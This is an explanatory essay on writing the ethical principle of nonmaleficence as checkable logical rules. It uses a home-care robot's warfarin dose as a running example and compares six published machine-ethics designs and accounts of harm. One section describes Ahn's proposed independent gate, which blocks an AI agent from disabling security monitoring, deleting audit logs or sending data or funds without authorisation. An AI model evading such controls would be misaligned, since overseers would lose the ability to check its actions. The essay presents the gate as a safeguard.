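# Writing ethical principles such as nonmaleficence as checkable logical rules

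## What is a checkable ethical predicate?

Nonmaleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Physicians have long known it as the maxim "do no harm", and since the late 1970s bioethicists have counted it among four basic principles of medical ethics. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of moral behaviour in machines, became interested in it because machines that work among people can hurt them. If someone can write the duty as a logical rule, a program can check a planned action against that rule before the machine acts.

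Writing such a rule means breaking the duty into statements that are true or false of an action, such as that it harms nobody or that somebody can undo it. Suppose a machine that looks after a patient at home is about to give her the evening dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much may make her bleed and too little may let a clot form, so withholding the tablet is not a safe default either. Before a program can clear this dose, somebody or something has to give it the relevant facts.

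### The four principles

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress defend four principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, whose first edition is dated 1979: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. Around the same time, Beauchamp was drafting the Belmont Report for a US national commission on research with human subjects. That report, dated 18 April 1979, has only three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. It includes "do not harm" as one of two rules under beneficence, alongside the rule to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms, whereas Beauchamp and Childress treat the duty not to harm as a separate principle.

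The British philosopher W. D. Ross had already made this separation. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) held that the duty not to injure others is distinct from the duty to do them good, and stricter. He argued that we do not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another.

*Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarizes nonmaleficence as the principle that one ought not to inflict evil or harm. Beneficence means preventing and removing harm, promoting good, and weighing the possible goods of an action against its possible harms. Respect for autonomy means leaving people's autonomous choices free of controlling constraints and helping them understand what they are choosing. Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who carries the burdens. At least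 three of these principles bear on the decision to give the warfarin. Beneficence favors giving it because it prevents clots, nonmaleficence counts against it to the extent that it may cause a bleed, and respect for autonomy matters because the patient may not want it tonight.

These principles can conflict, so the framework treats each as a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. The term is Ross's, and his example is a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, which he would feel justified in breaking to help the victims of an accident. The promise still counts when he breaks it, but helping the victims counts for more. Ross apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out false, whereas he meant an objective feature of the situation. The idea can be put in terms of reasons, though the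 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes this as controversial. On this account, if my act will injure someone, I have a moral reason not to do it, which is weighed with my other reasons. The book chapter *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* likewise treats the fact that an act will harm someone as a reason against it, which sufficiently important opposing reasons can outweigh.

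Ross and his successors differ slightly on which duty takes priority in a conflict, and the difference matters to anyone writing rules. Ross gave nonmaleficence more weight than beneficence from the start, so it takes a large benefit to justify a harm. Beauchamp and Childress refuse to rank the principles in advance, partly because they came to their book from different theories. Beauchamp leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and Childress towards a theory of binding rules. They noticed that both approaches could support the same principles but neither could support a convincing order among them. When critics read the book as putting autonomy first, Beauchamp and Childress reply that every principle gives way in some situations. For example, a public health threat can justify quarantine, and a threat to an innocent person can justify breaking a patient's confidence.

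Beauchamp and Childress offer two procedures instead of a ranking. Specification narrows a general norm by saying when, how and to whom it applies. Balancing is reasoning about which norm should prevail in a particular case. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts their example of a physician who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go later, and whether a colleague could take the emergency. This is sensible advice for a physician, but a program can't execute it. *Medical ethics*, a BMJ article in favour of the four principles, concedes that the approach provides no method for choosing between conflicting principles. Beauchamp and Childress also doubt that any general moral theory has ever produced a fully specified system of norms for health care.

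### From a principle to a rule

A predicate is a statement form that is true or false of a thing. In the predicate Reversible(a), the letter *a* stands for any action. Replacing *a* with a particular action, such as *d* for tonight's dose, gives Reversible(d), a statement that is either true or false. The sign ¬ (negation) means "not", so ¬Harms(d) is true exactly when Harms(d) is false. The sign ∧ (conjunction) means "and", and it forms a statement that is true only if every part is true. The arrow ← (implication) means "if", with the conclusion on the left and the conditions on the right.

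Implications run one way only, and this trips people up. Consider

BleedingRisk(p) ← TakesWarfarin(p)

for a patient *p*. From the fact that she takes warfarin, the risk follows. From the fact that she doesn't, nothing follows, since she may have a raised risk of bleeding for some other reason. A rule whose conditions fail is silent. Whether a program should treat the silence as a "no" is a separate convention, which its designer has to choose.

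We can use these tools to set out a principle in three layers. The top layer is the principle, here the duty not to harm. The bottom layer contains observations, such as an entry in the pill dispenser's log, a blood test result or the name of the nurse on duty. The middle layer contains intermediate predicates, such as whether the action harms anyone, whether anyone can undo it and whether a person oversees it. A bridge rule connects the middle layer to the top through an implication from the factual predicates to the ethical one. Grounding connects the bottom layer to the middle. It is the procedure that gives an intermediate predicate its truth value from records, sensors, tests or somebody's judgement.

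Most of the difficulty is in the middle layer, because people who agree on a principle may still disagree about what falls under it. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents with principles or guidelines for ethical AI and found non-maleficence in 60 of them. They counted security, safety, precaution, bodily and mental integrity and several other notions as non-maleficence, and they report that the documents differ substantially in how they interpret the principles. A rule-writer has to choose specific predicates, and each choice partly specifies what the principle covers.

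*Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* takes a first step by turning the principle into four more specific rules. These forbid killing others, making them suffer pain or other bad experiences, leaving them with an illness, injury or disability, and taking away goods or opportunities that they can legitimately claim. A nurse can look for an "injury" more easily than for a "harm". But the chapter calls these rules good rules of thumb for everyday life and adds that they work less well in difficult cases, where one has to go back to the underlying harms. In the Belmont Report, the national commission described similar problems with codes of research ethics. It observed that specific rules are often inadequate to complex situations, sometimes conflict, and are frequently hard to interpret, and it offered broad principles as the remedy. Writing a principle as a rule for a program goes from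 broad principles back to specific rules, so one should expect the problems the commission described.

"Checkable" can mean two things. The first is that a program, given the truth values of the input predicates (those that come to the rules from outside), can work out whether the ethical predicate follows. This is easy for rules as simple as the ones here, and any two correct programs will agree. The second is that a person can also find out from the patient, the records and the equipment whether each input is true. This is much harder. A spreadsheet will add up a column of invoices correctly whether or not the invoices are genuine, so a correct total doesn't show that anyone has checked the books.

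### The draft rule and the evening dose

Here is a rule for illustration. It comes from no published source, and it has faults.

Nonmaleficent(a) ← ¬Harms(a) ∧ Reversible(a) ∧ Overseen(a)

Under this rule, an action is nonmaleficent if it harms nobody, it is reversible and a person oversees it. Only the first condition comes from the duty as Ross or Beauchamp and Childress understand it. Many harmless actions are irreversible, and a lack of oversight does not make a harmless action harmful. The other two conditions are safeguards that allow somebody to notice and put things right if the judgement about harm is mistaken. One could reasonably class them under other principles. Jobin and colleagues, for example, put reversibility under justice and fairness, next to remedy and redress.

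If *d* is the evening dose and we assume, without evidence, that all three inputs are true, the derivation takes six lines.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Harms(d) | assumption |
| 2 | Reversible(d) | assumption |
| 3 | Overseen(d) | assumption |
| 4 | ¬Harms(d) ∧ Reversible(d) ∧ Overseen(d) | lines 1, 2 and 3, joined by "and" |
| 5 | Nonmaleficent(d) ← ¬Harms(d) ∧ Reversible(d) ∧ Overseen(d) | the draft rule, with *d* in place of *a* |
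| 6 | Nonmaleficent(d) | lines 4 and 5: the conditions hold, so the conclusion does |

Every step is valid, and a very small program could produce the table. Without line 3, line 4 doesn't follow and the derivation stops. The program has then failed to show that the dose isn't maleficent, which is different from showing that it is.

Line 6 also concerns only one of the four principles. If the patient said at supper that she wants no more tablets, line 6 still holds, but the assistant also has a strong reason not to press the tablet on her. Ross would have objected to a program that derived what the assistant ought to do, all things considered. He thought that judgements about particular duties never follow logically from general principles, just as one can't deduce how beautiful a poem is on the whole from a list of its good and bad lines. Whether facts can entail even a verdict under one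 principle is a separate dispute.

The hard part is justifying the assumptions, such as line 1, which says that the dose harms nobody. The prescribing doctor might vouch for it, but she wrote the prescription some weeks ago. The dispenser's log can confirm that the tablet is the one she ordered, and the last blood test can confirm that the patient's clotting was in the intended range on the day of the test. But if another doctor started the patient yesterday on an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin, and nobody has updated the record, line 1 may be false even though all this evidence is correct. Each dose also carries some risk of bleeding, and somebody has to decide whether exposing the patient to that risk already counts as harming her. Ross would add that any act will probably contribute in time to good or evil for many people, in ways we know nothing about, so ¬Harms(d),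 read strictly, is a claim about the whole future that no one is in a position to make.

A pharmacist can judge whether a dose is reversible only after someone specifies whether reversing it means taking back the tablet before the patient swallows it, countering the drug's effect on her blood, or repairing the damage if a bleed occurs. The answer is different for each and depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. The assistant's software can log that a nurse had the video link open at eight o'clock, which makes oversight seem the easiest of the three to check, but the log is rather weak evidence that the nurse was watching or could have stopped the dose in time.

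In all three cases, the available evidence supports a claim close to the input, but not the input itself. One could try to fix this by adding rules that derive ¬Harms(d) from, say, a valid prescription, a recent blood test and no new medicines. The inputs would then be closer to what records can show, but somebody would have to defend the claim that these conditions are enough. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* calls principles "empty of content" and therefore treats relevant and accurate facts as essential to reasoning from them. The draft rule also depends on such facts, because it contains nothing about warfarin, blood or this patient.

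Despite the trouble with its inputs, the rule has two advantages. The first is predictability. The same inputs give the same verdict every evening, so the patient's family and the assistant's manufacturer can work out beforehand what it will do, and a tester can try all eight combinations of the three inputs. The second is that each verdict comes with its explanation. If a relative asks why the assistant went ahead, the six lines are the actual grounds on which the program cleared the dose, whereas a person might produce a justification after the fact. Researchers in machine ethics have built working systems with these aims. Some care is needed because neither advantage depends on the inputs being true. A program with a wrong value for Harms will be wrong in the same way every night, and its explanation will look just as orderly.

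The benefit that survives best, I would argue on the rule-writers' behalf, is that a written rule forces people to say where they disagree.

Suppose the patient's daughter thinks the assistant should not have given the dose, and the visiting nurse thinks it should have. Without the rule, they may argue for some time over the word "harm". With the rule, the daughter has to say whether she disputes an input or the rule itself. If she denies an input, for example that anyone was really watching, they can check the evidence. She might instead accept all three inputs but deny that they are enough, because her mother was confused and frightened and the rule has no condition about that. Logs and blood tests can't settle that disagreement, so the nurse has to defend the rule.

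## How have principles been written as rules?

Few researchers have written the duty not to harm as a rule. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) reviewed 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and listed two works under "Do No Harm", compared with more than twenty under utilitarianism. Six designs published since 2020 show the main ways of writing such a rule. All six use handwritten rules, whereas some other systems learn theirs from cases that ethicists have judged. The draft rule left Harms(a) undefined, so it is worth checking whether the published designs define it.

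### Ruling out plans by their outcomes

Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, write three rules about harm in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A statement such as "an employee is injured" can be false in one situation and true in the next, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial situation to a final one. Each rule is a filter that takes the set of available plans and returns the permissible ones. The strictest of the three is Harm Avoidance:

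A plan π is permissible exactly when every statement φ with harmful(φ) is either false after π or true after every available plan.

The final clause allows harms that no available plan avoids. No New Harm applies the same test only to harmful statements that were false at the start, so it keeps a robot from adding harms. Remove Harm applies it only to those that were true at the start, so it requires the robot to remove existing harms where it can. A plan therefore passes Harm Avoidance exactly when it passes both No New Harm and Remove Harm.

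Limarga and colleagues give the example of a fire on the top floor of a building full of employees. A robot can evacuate the employees, put out the fire, or set off the alarm and call the fire department, either singly or one after another. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them at once, and the damage to the building grows as long as the fire burns. The researchers ran the three rules with three different choices of what counts as harmful.

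| What counts as harmful | No New Harm permits | Remove Harm permits | Harm Avoidance permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Evacuate first | Every plan | Evacuate first |
| Fire damage | Every plan | Extinguish first | Extinguish first |
| Both equally | Evacuate first | Extinguish first | No plan |

"Evacuate first" refers to the five plans that begin with evacuation, and "extinguish first" to the five that begin with putting out the fire. If only injuries count as harm, there is no harm at the start, so Remove Harm permits every plan, even those that end with injured employees. If only fire damage counts, the harm exists from the start, and No New Harm permits every plan instead. If both count, the three rules give three different results.

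No plan is permissible in the last row, despite the clause about unavoidable harms, because the clause applies to each harm separately. One plan avoids the injuries and another avoids the damage, so both harms count as avoidable, but no plan avoids both. Limarga and colleagues accept this result, since every option in a moral dilemma may violate the principle. Someone still has to decide what the robot in the burning building does next.

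The same problem can arise with the evening dose of warfarin. Suppose someone lists both a bleed and a clot as harmful, and the model predicts a bleed if the assistant gives the tablet and a clot if it doesn't. No New Harm then permits neither giving the tablet nor withholding it. In reality both outcomes are uncertain, and these rules can't express probabilities. Limarga and colleagues leave uncertainty and degrees of harm to future work.

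The clause also makes the verdict on a dose depend on which other plans the assistant's software considers. If the only plan is to give the tablet, any harm that follows occurs under every available plan, so the dose passes however dangerous it is. If ringing the nurse first is also an option, the same dose may fail. Limarga and colleagues show more generally that the verdicts of all three rules can depend on which alternatives are available, so whoever lists the options has some control over what counts as harmless.

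The designer states which sentences are harmful, and each one either is or isn't. Limarga and colleagues also tried scoring outcomes by their overall goodness, but they then had to decide how much fire damage is as bad as one injured employee. A yes-or-no list avoids that decision, but the lack of a way to compare harms is also why the last row of the table has an empty answer.

Felix Lindner and colleagues proposed a do-no-harm test that needs no comparison with other plans. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes their general idea as reducing moral permissibility to model checking, in which a program tests whether a formula is true in a model. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, restate the test as follows:

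¬Caused(p) ← Bad(p), for every fact *p* that holds at the end of the plan

The plan must not cause any bad facts. A fact is bad if its utility, a number supplied with the model, is below zero. The plan causes a fact if the fact holds at the end and is an effect of some action in the plan.

One worked example is the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for five people stuck on a track and a man can pull a lever to divert it towards one person on another track. The model assigns −5 to the death of the five and −1 to the death of the one. Pulling the lever causes the one person's death, so that plan fails. Refraining has no effect in the model except that the episode ends. The five people die, but no action in the plan causes their deaths, so refraining passes. This result doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, and refraining would still pass with five thousand people on the track.

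The rules of Limarga and colleagues produce different results on the same model when both outcomes are listed as harmful. No New Harm, like the do-no-harm test, permits only refraining. Remove Harm permits only pulling, because the five were in danger from the start and pulling removes that danger. Harm Avoidance permits neither.

The result depends a good deal on what the modeller lists as an effect. If Krarup and colleagues had listed the death of the five as an effect of refraining, refraining would have failed too. In the warfarin example, if the model lists a bleed as an effect of giving the tablet but lists no effects of withholding it, withholding passes every evening, whatever the risk of a clot. Before the program runs, the modeller has already settled the difficult question of whether an omission can harm someone.

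Krarup and colleagues also formalise a rule against inherently bad actions, which depends even more plainly on the modeller. Pulling the lever passes because its utility is zero. Pushing a man off a bridge to stop the train fails, and only a negative number entered for pushing could produce that difference in the formula.

They did test whether people can understand such rules. The 245 people in their analysis read a robot's verdict on the lever case with a short explanation, then predicted its verdict on the bridge case. Those who had read the do-no-harm explanation thought the robot less likely to approve of pushing than did those who had read a utilitarian one. So people can pick up a principle from one explained case, which supports the claim that written rules make a machine more predictable. The evidence is limited to one pair of dilemmas and doesn't show whether −1 and −5 were the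 right numbers.

### Ranking, scoring and weighing

A filter that returns nothing is of little use to an assistant with a tablet in the dispenser at eight o'clock. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, look for the better of two bad options instead. They give each ethical property, such as protecting life or telling the truth, a priority. For each candidate action, a yes-or-no flag records whether the action violates the property. The comparison works like this:

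Action *a* is better than action *b* exactly when V(a, k) < V(b, k)

Here V(a, k) is the number of properties of priority *k* that *a* violates, and *k* is the highest priority at which the two actions differ. The program starts at the highest priority, moves down until it finds a difference, and ignores all lower priorities.

In their main example, an attacker asks where a certain person is.

| Action | Protection of life (priority 100) | Truthfulness (priority 50) |
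|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Violated | Satisfied |
| Give false information | Satisfied | Violated |

At priority 100, telling the truth has one violation and lying has none, so lying is preferred. This doesn't require a rule that permits lying to save a life. The two properties don't mention each other, and the output can still show that the lie violated truthfulness. This fits Ross's point that an overridden duty still counts, though he would not have agreed to a fixed ranking. The numbers only rank the properties, so 100 isn't twice as important as 50, and one violation at 100 outweighs any number of violations at lower priorities.

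Drechsler and Plump also let a designer declare a property hard, as they do with non-discrimination. The program then rejects any action that violates a hard property if some alternative violates none. If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that the model can't rank one above the other, and a person can make the choice. This seems better than breaking the tie arbitrarily, because the result would wrongly look like a moral judgement.

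Suppose the patient has refused her warfarin. If giving and withholding the tablet are both flagged as endangering life, or neither is, they tie at 100. If they also tie on serious harm at 90, respect for autonomy decides at 70, and the assistant withholds the tablet. But if only withholding is flagged as endangering life, the assistant prefers to give her the tablet against her will. Drechsler and Plump describe the property as avoiding "substantial danger to human life", so the outcome depends on whether one missed tablet is a substantial danger, which the program cannot determine.

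In Drechsler and Plump's C code, the function that checks for serious harm is one line long. It returns the value of a field called `cause_serious_harm`, so the result depends on how that field was set. Drechsler and Plump write that an "abstraction layer" has to translate a real situation into flags, and that a formally correct decision may still be inappropriate if that layer has, for example, classified manipulation as honest persuasion.

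Where Formal Raising ranks, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025), in *ApplE*, add up scores. ApplE is an ontology, a structured vocabulary of classes and relations over which a program can reason, and its rules class actions as morally right, wrong or grey. Simplified, the rule for wrong actions is:

MorallyWrong(a) ← (severity × utility × duration) + intention + violated principle + upheld principle < 0

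The three multiplied scores describe a consequence of the action. Aijaz and colleagues apply the rule to a doctor who prescribed thirty tablets of the opioid OxyContin to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor meant well and wanted to save the patient repeated visits, but broke policy and did not fully understand how addictive the drug was. The tablets relieved the pain, but the patient became addicted. Under the rule, the prescription was morally wrong.

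In this design, nonmaleficence is a condition of the rule. The user enters that the prescription violates nonmaleficence and upholds beneficence, and the rule uses these entries to conclude "morally wrong". Running ApplE therefore can't establish whether the prescription is nonmaleficent, because the user has to supply that answer. The draft rule instead starts from facts and produces a verdict about nonmaleficence.

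The arithmetic also doesn't weigh one consequence against another, because the rule applies to each consequence separately. Suppose, with invented scores, that addiction gets 3 for severity, −1 for utility and 2 for duration, which multiply to −6. Good intention and upheld beneficence add 1 each, and violated nonmaleficence subtracts 1. The sum is −5, so the prescription counts as wrong. Pain relief, with 1 for each of its three scores, gives a sum of 2, but this doesn't offset the −5, because the rule applies as soon as any one combination of entries satisfies it. As printed, the rule also doesn't require that the agent whose intention it adds be the one who performed the action. This makes no difference with a single doctor in the data, but it might with two.

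Checking an action beforehand is also difficult because some entries depend on what happens afterwards. The entries for the opioid case include the addiction, which nobody could have recorded on the day of the prescription. For the evening dose, somebody would have to score the severity and duration of a bleed that may never happen. Aijaz and colleagues present their classifications as indicative and expect the rules to work better where a case leans clearly to one side.

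Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, discuss a case very close to the warfarin one. A care robot brings a patient medicine that would very likely help, and the patient refuses it. Baldi and colleagues treat ethical principles as assumptions that other arguments can defeat, which they offer as a model of Ross's prima facie duties. Two rules lead from principles and facts to actions:

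GiveMeds ← Risk ∧ ActBeneficently

DontGiveMeds ← Refuses ∧ RespectAutonomy

Two more rules create the conflict. Giving medicine to a patient who refuses it defeats the assumption that the robot respects autonomy, and not giving it to a patient at risk defeats the assumption that the robot acts beneficently. This leaves two consistent positions, in which the robot either acts beneficently and gives the medicine or respects autonomy and doesn't give it. If the patient hadn't refused, the robot would satisfy both principles and give the medicine.

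So far the program only lays out the disagreement, which Baldi and colleagues consider a merit because it leaves the decision to a person. To guide that person, they attach weights to the facts, though not to the principles. In the example, risk has a weight of 0.7 and the patient's refusal 0.9, which the program stores as 7 and 9. A chain of reasoning takes the lowest weight among its facts, so the attack on autonomy and the attack on beneficence both weigh 7. A user willing to tolerate an inconsistency of 7 can ignore both attacks and keep both principles. In this third position the program derives both actions, with a weight of 7 for giving the medicine and 9 for not giving it. Baldi and colleagues conclude that there is a slight recommendation for the robot not to give it.

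Tracing the weights back through the rules shows that this recommendation depends on comparing the two inputs. The robot should hold back because the 9 for reluctance is greater than the 7 for danger. It is not obvious that these numbers are on the same scale, or who could determine whether they are.

The risk figure comes from a separate system based on fuzzy logic, which turns ratings such as the severity of an illness into a level of risk. In Baldi and colleagues' description of that system, a patient rated 90 per cent for severity and 80 per cent for reduced mental capacity gets a risk of 95 per cent. In the weighted example, they assume a risk of 0.7 for a patient with the same ratings. With 0.95, the robot would instead slightly favour giving the medicine. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but the difference shows how much a carer would need to know about the source of the risk figure.

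Experts write the rules in this design. The printed example has no rule for nonmaleficence, and the danger of leaving the patient untreated appears under beneficence. Baldi and colleagues mention that the medicine may have harmful side effects, and they put a fuller example with all four principles online. Taking warfarin and going without it are both dangerous, so a rule-writer would need at least one more fact and one more weight to cover it.

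### Replacing the principle with a list of prohibited acts

The designs above all keep some word such as "harmful", "bad", "violated" or "risk" in their rules. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) tries to remove such words. Ahn starts from the principle that an AI must not, on its own and beyond its authority, do gross harm to human life, dignity or fundamental rights, or evade legitimate human control. But Ahn concedes that "harm" and "human control" are too abstract for a machine to determine whether an act violates the principle. A designer therefore has to break the principle down into acts that a monitor can recognise.

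For an AI agent that does office work, Ahn suggests four prohibitions:

- transferring funds to external accounts without explicit authorisation
- sending personal or confidential data to unauthorised addresses
- disabling security monitoring or deleting audit logs
- finalising high-impact legal, medical or administrative judgements without review by an authorised person

A gate independent of the AI checks each external action before it takes effect and returns "allow", "hold" or "deny". If the gate can't determine whether a condition is met, it must never treat this as permission for an irreversible, high-risk action. Each prohibition also has a written record that includes the interest the prohibition protects, who can approve an exception and how to appeal. In one of Ahn's sample records, a clinical one, the gate holds a final high-impact decision proposed by the AI if no authorised clinician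 has taken part, while the AI continues to offer verified decision support.

This makes the principle easier to check. Two auditors who look at the same transfer will probably agree on whether it had the required approvals, but they might argue for a long time about whether it harmed anyone. It also reduces the temptation to let the AI judge itself, because the conditions refer to permissions and events that other systems record.

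However, the list can allow actions that violate the principle and block actions that don't. The clinical record contains nothing about bleeding. If it is the only record that applies and an authorised doctor prescribed the warfarin, the gate lets the assistant go ahead, even if the patient started an interacting antibiotic the day before. A rule-writer could prohibit giving warfarin soon after a new antibiotic without a fresh blood test, and then add rules for other interactions, but each rule covers only a danger that somebody has thought of. The gate would also stop the assistant from sending the patient's medication list to an emergency room whose address nobody had approved, although sending it might save her life.

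Ahn anticipates part of this, saying that the four prohibitions are not a universal list and that designers have to justify their own list for each setting. Where the list and the principle conflict, Ahn wants this reported as a limit on what the list covers, not hidden in a single compliance score. People therefore still judge the list against the principle, but they do so outside the program. The program also still contains some evaluative words, since somebody has to decide which decisions are "high-impact". Ahn has not implemented or tested the proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how often such a gate would stop the wrong things.

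### Does every design need to be told what is harmful?

Five of the six designs require people to enter a judgement about harm, though the form differs. The designs by Limarga and colleagues and by Krarup and colleagues need labels for outcomes, such as an injury or a death. The rule still has to assess each plan from these labels. One label can be used for many plans, and people are more likely to agree that an injury is bad than that a particular plan is. The designs by Drechsler and Plump and by Aijaz and colleagues need labels for the action itself, such as "this action causes serious harm" or "this prescription violates nonmaleficence", so whoever enters the label has already made most of the judgement. Baldi and colleagues' design needs a figure for the risk of harm to the patient. Ahn's design mostly uses ordinary facts about approvals and addresses, and the judgement about harm is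 made when someone chooses the list.

Hand-written rules don't always need harm as an input. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic for judging an action together with its purpose. In one example, a woman called Karli intends to murder a rival candidate in order to get and keep a job. The logic applies Kant's test of whether one could will that everyone act in the same way. If others did as Karli does, somebody who wanted the job would murder her and she wouldn't keep it, so her plan defeats itself. The derivation doesn't need a statement that murder is harmful, but a person must still supply two judgements about causes and motives: that murdering rivals secures the job only if nobody murders you, and that somebody else wants it. The derivation shows that the murder is impermissible, but not that it harms anyone.

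*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* also objects that existing approaches would either forbid surgery or need people to write in an exception. This is too strong as applied to Formal Raising. Cutting the patient open would violate the property about serious harm, which has priority 90, while leaving her to die would violate the one about life, which has priority 100, so surgery is preferred without an exception. The objection is right that moral judgement has to come from somewhere, and here it comes from whoever ranked life above bodily harm.

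These inputs do not always come from the people who wrote the rule. If the assistant gives a tablet it should have withheld, the mistake may lie in a modeller's work, an institution's ranking, a risk estimate or an out-of-date permission, depending on the design.

| Design | Form of the rule | Treatment of conflict | Input predicates | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limarga and colleagues | Permit plans that avoid every avoidable harm, every new one or every existing one | May permit no plan | Which statements are harmful; which plans are available; how each plan ends | The modeller |
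| Krarup and colleagues | No bad final fact may be an effect of the plan | Does not weigh harms against each other; inaction passes if the model gives it no bad effects | Utility of each fact; effects of each action | The modeller |
| Drechsler and Plump | Fewest violations at the highest priority where two actions differ | Fixed priorities; reports ties | A violation flag for each property and action | An abstraction layer outside the reasoner; an institution sets the priorities |
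| Aijaz and colleagues | An action is wrong if its scores sum to less than zero | Adds scores, one consequence at a time | Principles violated and upheld; intention; severity, utility and duration of consequences | Whoever enters the case |
| Baldi and colleagues | Principles are assumptions that arguments can defeat | Sets out rival positions with weights and leaves the choice to a person | Risk to the patient; the patient's refusal; a weight for each | A fuzzy-logic system for the risk and perhaps the refusal; experts write the rules |
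| Ahn | A list of prohibited acts, checked before the act takes effect | A critical prohibition overrides any benefit; unclear cases wait | Authorisation, destination, confidentiality, presence of a clinician | Permission records and an independent monitor; the policy's owner writes the list |

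## What counts as harm in a rule?

Whoever sets the `cause_serious_harm` flag in Drechsler and Plump's program, or the value of Harms(d) in the draft rule, answers several questions with a single yes or no. They have to decide what to compare the patient's evening with, whether a small injury counts when it comes with a larger benefit, whether the assistant's purpose matters, and how far into the future to look. For the evening dose of warfarin, different answers lead to different verdicts.

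### Worse off than what?

Philosophers who write about harm mostly start from a comparison: an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. They call this the counterfactual comparative account, because one side of the comparison is something that didn't happen. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it for events. An event is harmful overall for a person exactly when she is better off in the closest possible world without it (roughly, the one that differs least from ours) than she is as a result of it. Written as a rule for actions, it looks like this:

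Harms(a, p) ← W(p, b) > W(p, a)

Here W(p, a) is how well person *p* fares overall if *a* happens, and *b* is the baseline, the alternative course of events. In the draft rule, Harms(a) means that *a* harms at least one person.

Two rivals to the counterfactual account would be easier to program. A historical account compares a person's condition before and after the act, so it needs only two readings. A noncomparative account looks only for an intrinsically bad state, such as pain. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* rejects both. If a careless pharmacist supplies only part of the dose that a sick child needs, the child improves, but less than she would have on the full dose, and a comparison with her earlier state misses the harm. A noncomparative account can't explain why death harms anyone, because the dead aren't in any state. The historical account can also miss the benefit of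 a preventive drug such as warfarin, because a patient who is no better on Tuesday than on Monday may have avoided a stroke by taking it. But the counterfactual account needs a value for a situation that never occurred, and whether any data can supply one is a separate question.

It also needs a baseline. Suppose the patient started her antibiotic yesterday and her outcome depends only on tonight's tablet, which is medically unrealistic but simplifies the arithmetic. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, a full tablet leads to a bleed and scores 0.6, while no tablet leads to a clot and a stroke and scores 0.2. Half a tablet, which a pharmacist would advise if the assistant rang, leads to neither and scores 1. Usual care is to follow the prescription and give the full tablet.

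| Baseline | Giving the full tablet (0.6) | Withholding it (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No action (0.2) | No harm: she is better off by 0.4 | No harm: no difference |
| Usual care (0.6) | No harm: no difference | Harm: she is worse off by 0.4 |
| Best available action (1) | Harm: she is worse off by 0.4 | Harm: she is worse off by 0.8 |

A rule that measures harm against a baseline can never count the baseline action itself as harm. If the baseline is no action, withholding the tablet can't count as harm. If it is usual care, following the prescription can't. If it is the best available action, anything worse counts as harm, even when an assistant gives a good dose and a marginally better one was available. The size of the harm also depends on the baseline. The harm from withholding the tablet is 0, 0.4 or 0.8, although the patient has the same stroke in all three rows.

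Hanna's wording seems to avoid the choice, since its baseline is whatever would have happened otherwise. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) includes a case from the literature that shows the problem with this baseline. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and he would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is better off than he would have been, yet the Joker has plainly harmed him. Similarly, the full tablet looks harmless if a software fault would otherwise have made the assistant dispense two.

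Philosophers have proposed other baselines. Daniel Immerman's "Worse than Nothing Account" uses what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that it fails when an agent does several things at once. Suppose the assistant gives a patient a harmful tablet while calling an ambulance because she has fallen. If it had done nothing, she would have lain on the floor all night, so the account doesn't count giving the tablet as harmful. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, holds that only some alternatives are relevant in any given situation. Alastair Norcross thinks the context in which people discuss an act determines the comparison, a view that *Some Acts Really Harm* opposes. A rule-writer needn't settle this dispute but does have to put some *b* into the rule. If the rule leaves *b*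 unstated, whoever enters the value will choose one, perhaps without noticing.

### Preemption, golf clubs and doing without harm

Even with an agreed baseline, the counterfactual account has trouble with some cases. In one from the philosopher Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack leaves him no worse off and, on this account, doesn't harm him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect.

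A similar case could arise in home care. The assistant misreads a label and gives a patient a double dose at eight o'clock, and the patient bleeds. A visiting nurse had misread the same label and would have given the double dose five minutes later, so the patient would have bled anyway. Under a rule that counts an act as harm only if it leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, the assistant has harmed nobody.

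*Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* accepts this kind of verdict in its own example, in which a man dies of an aneurysm one second before a firing squad shoots him. There is no reason to spend resources preventing the aneurysm unless someone can also stop the firing squad. The chapter suggests that if it is wrong to kill a man who is about to die, that may be because killing him violates his rights. This answer is reasonable for somebody deciding what to prevent, but it is much less useful in a program that checks only for harm, because the rule would not flag the double dose. Another answer is that the two events harm the victim together, though neither does so alone. In *Plural harm*, Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022) doubt that this solves the problem, and a rule based on this answer would have to cover combinations of acts by different agents.

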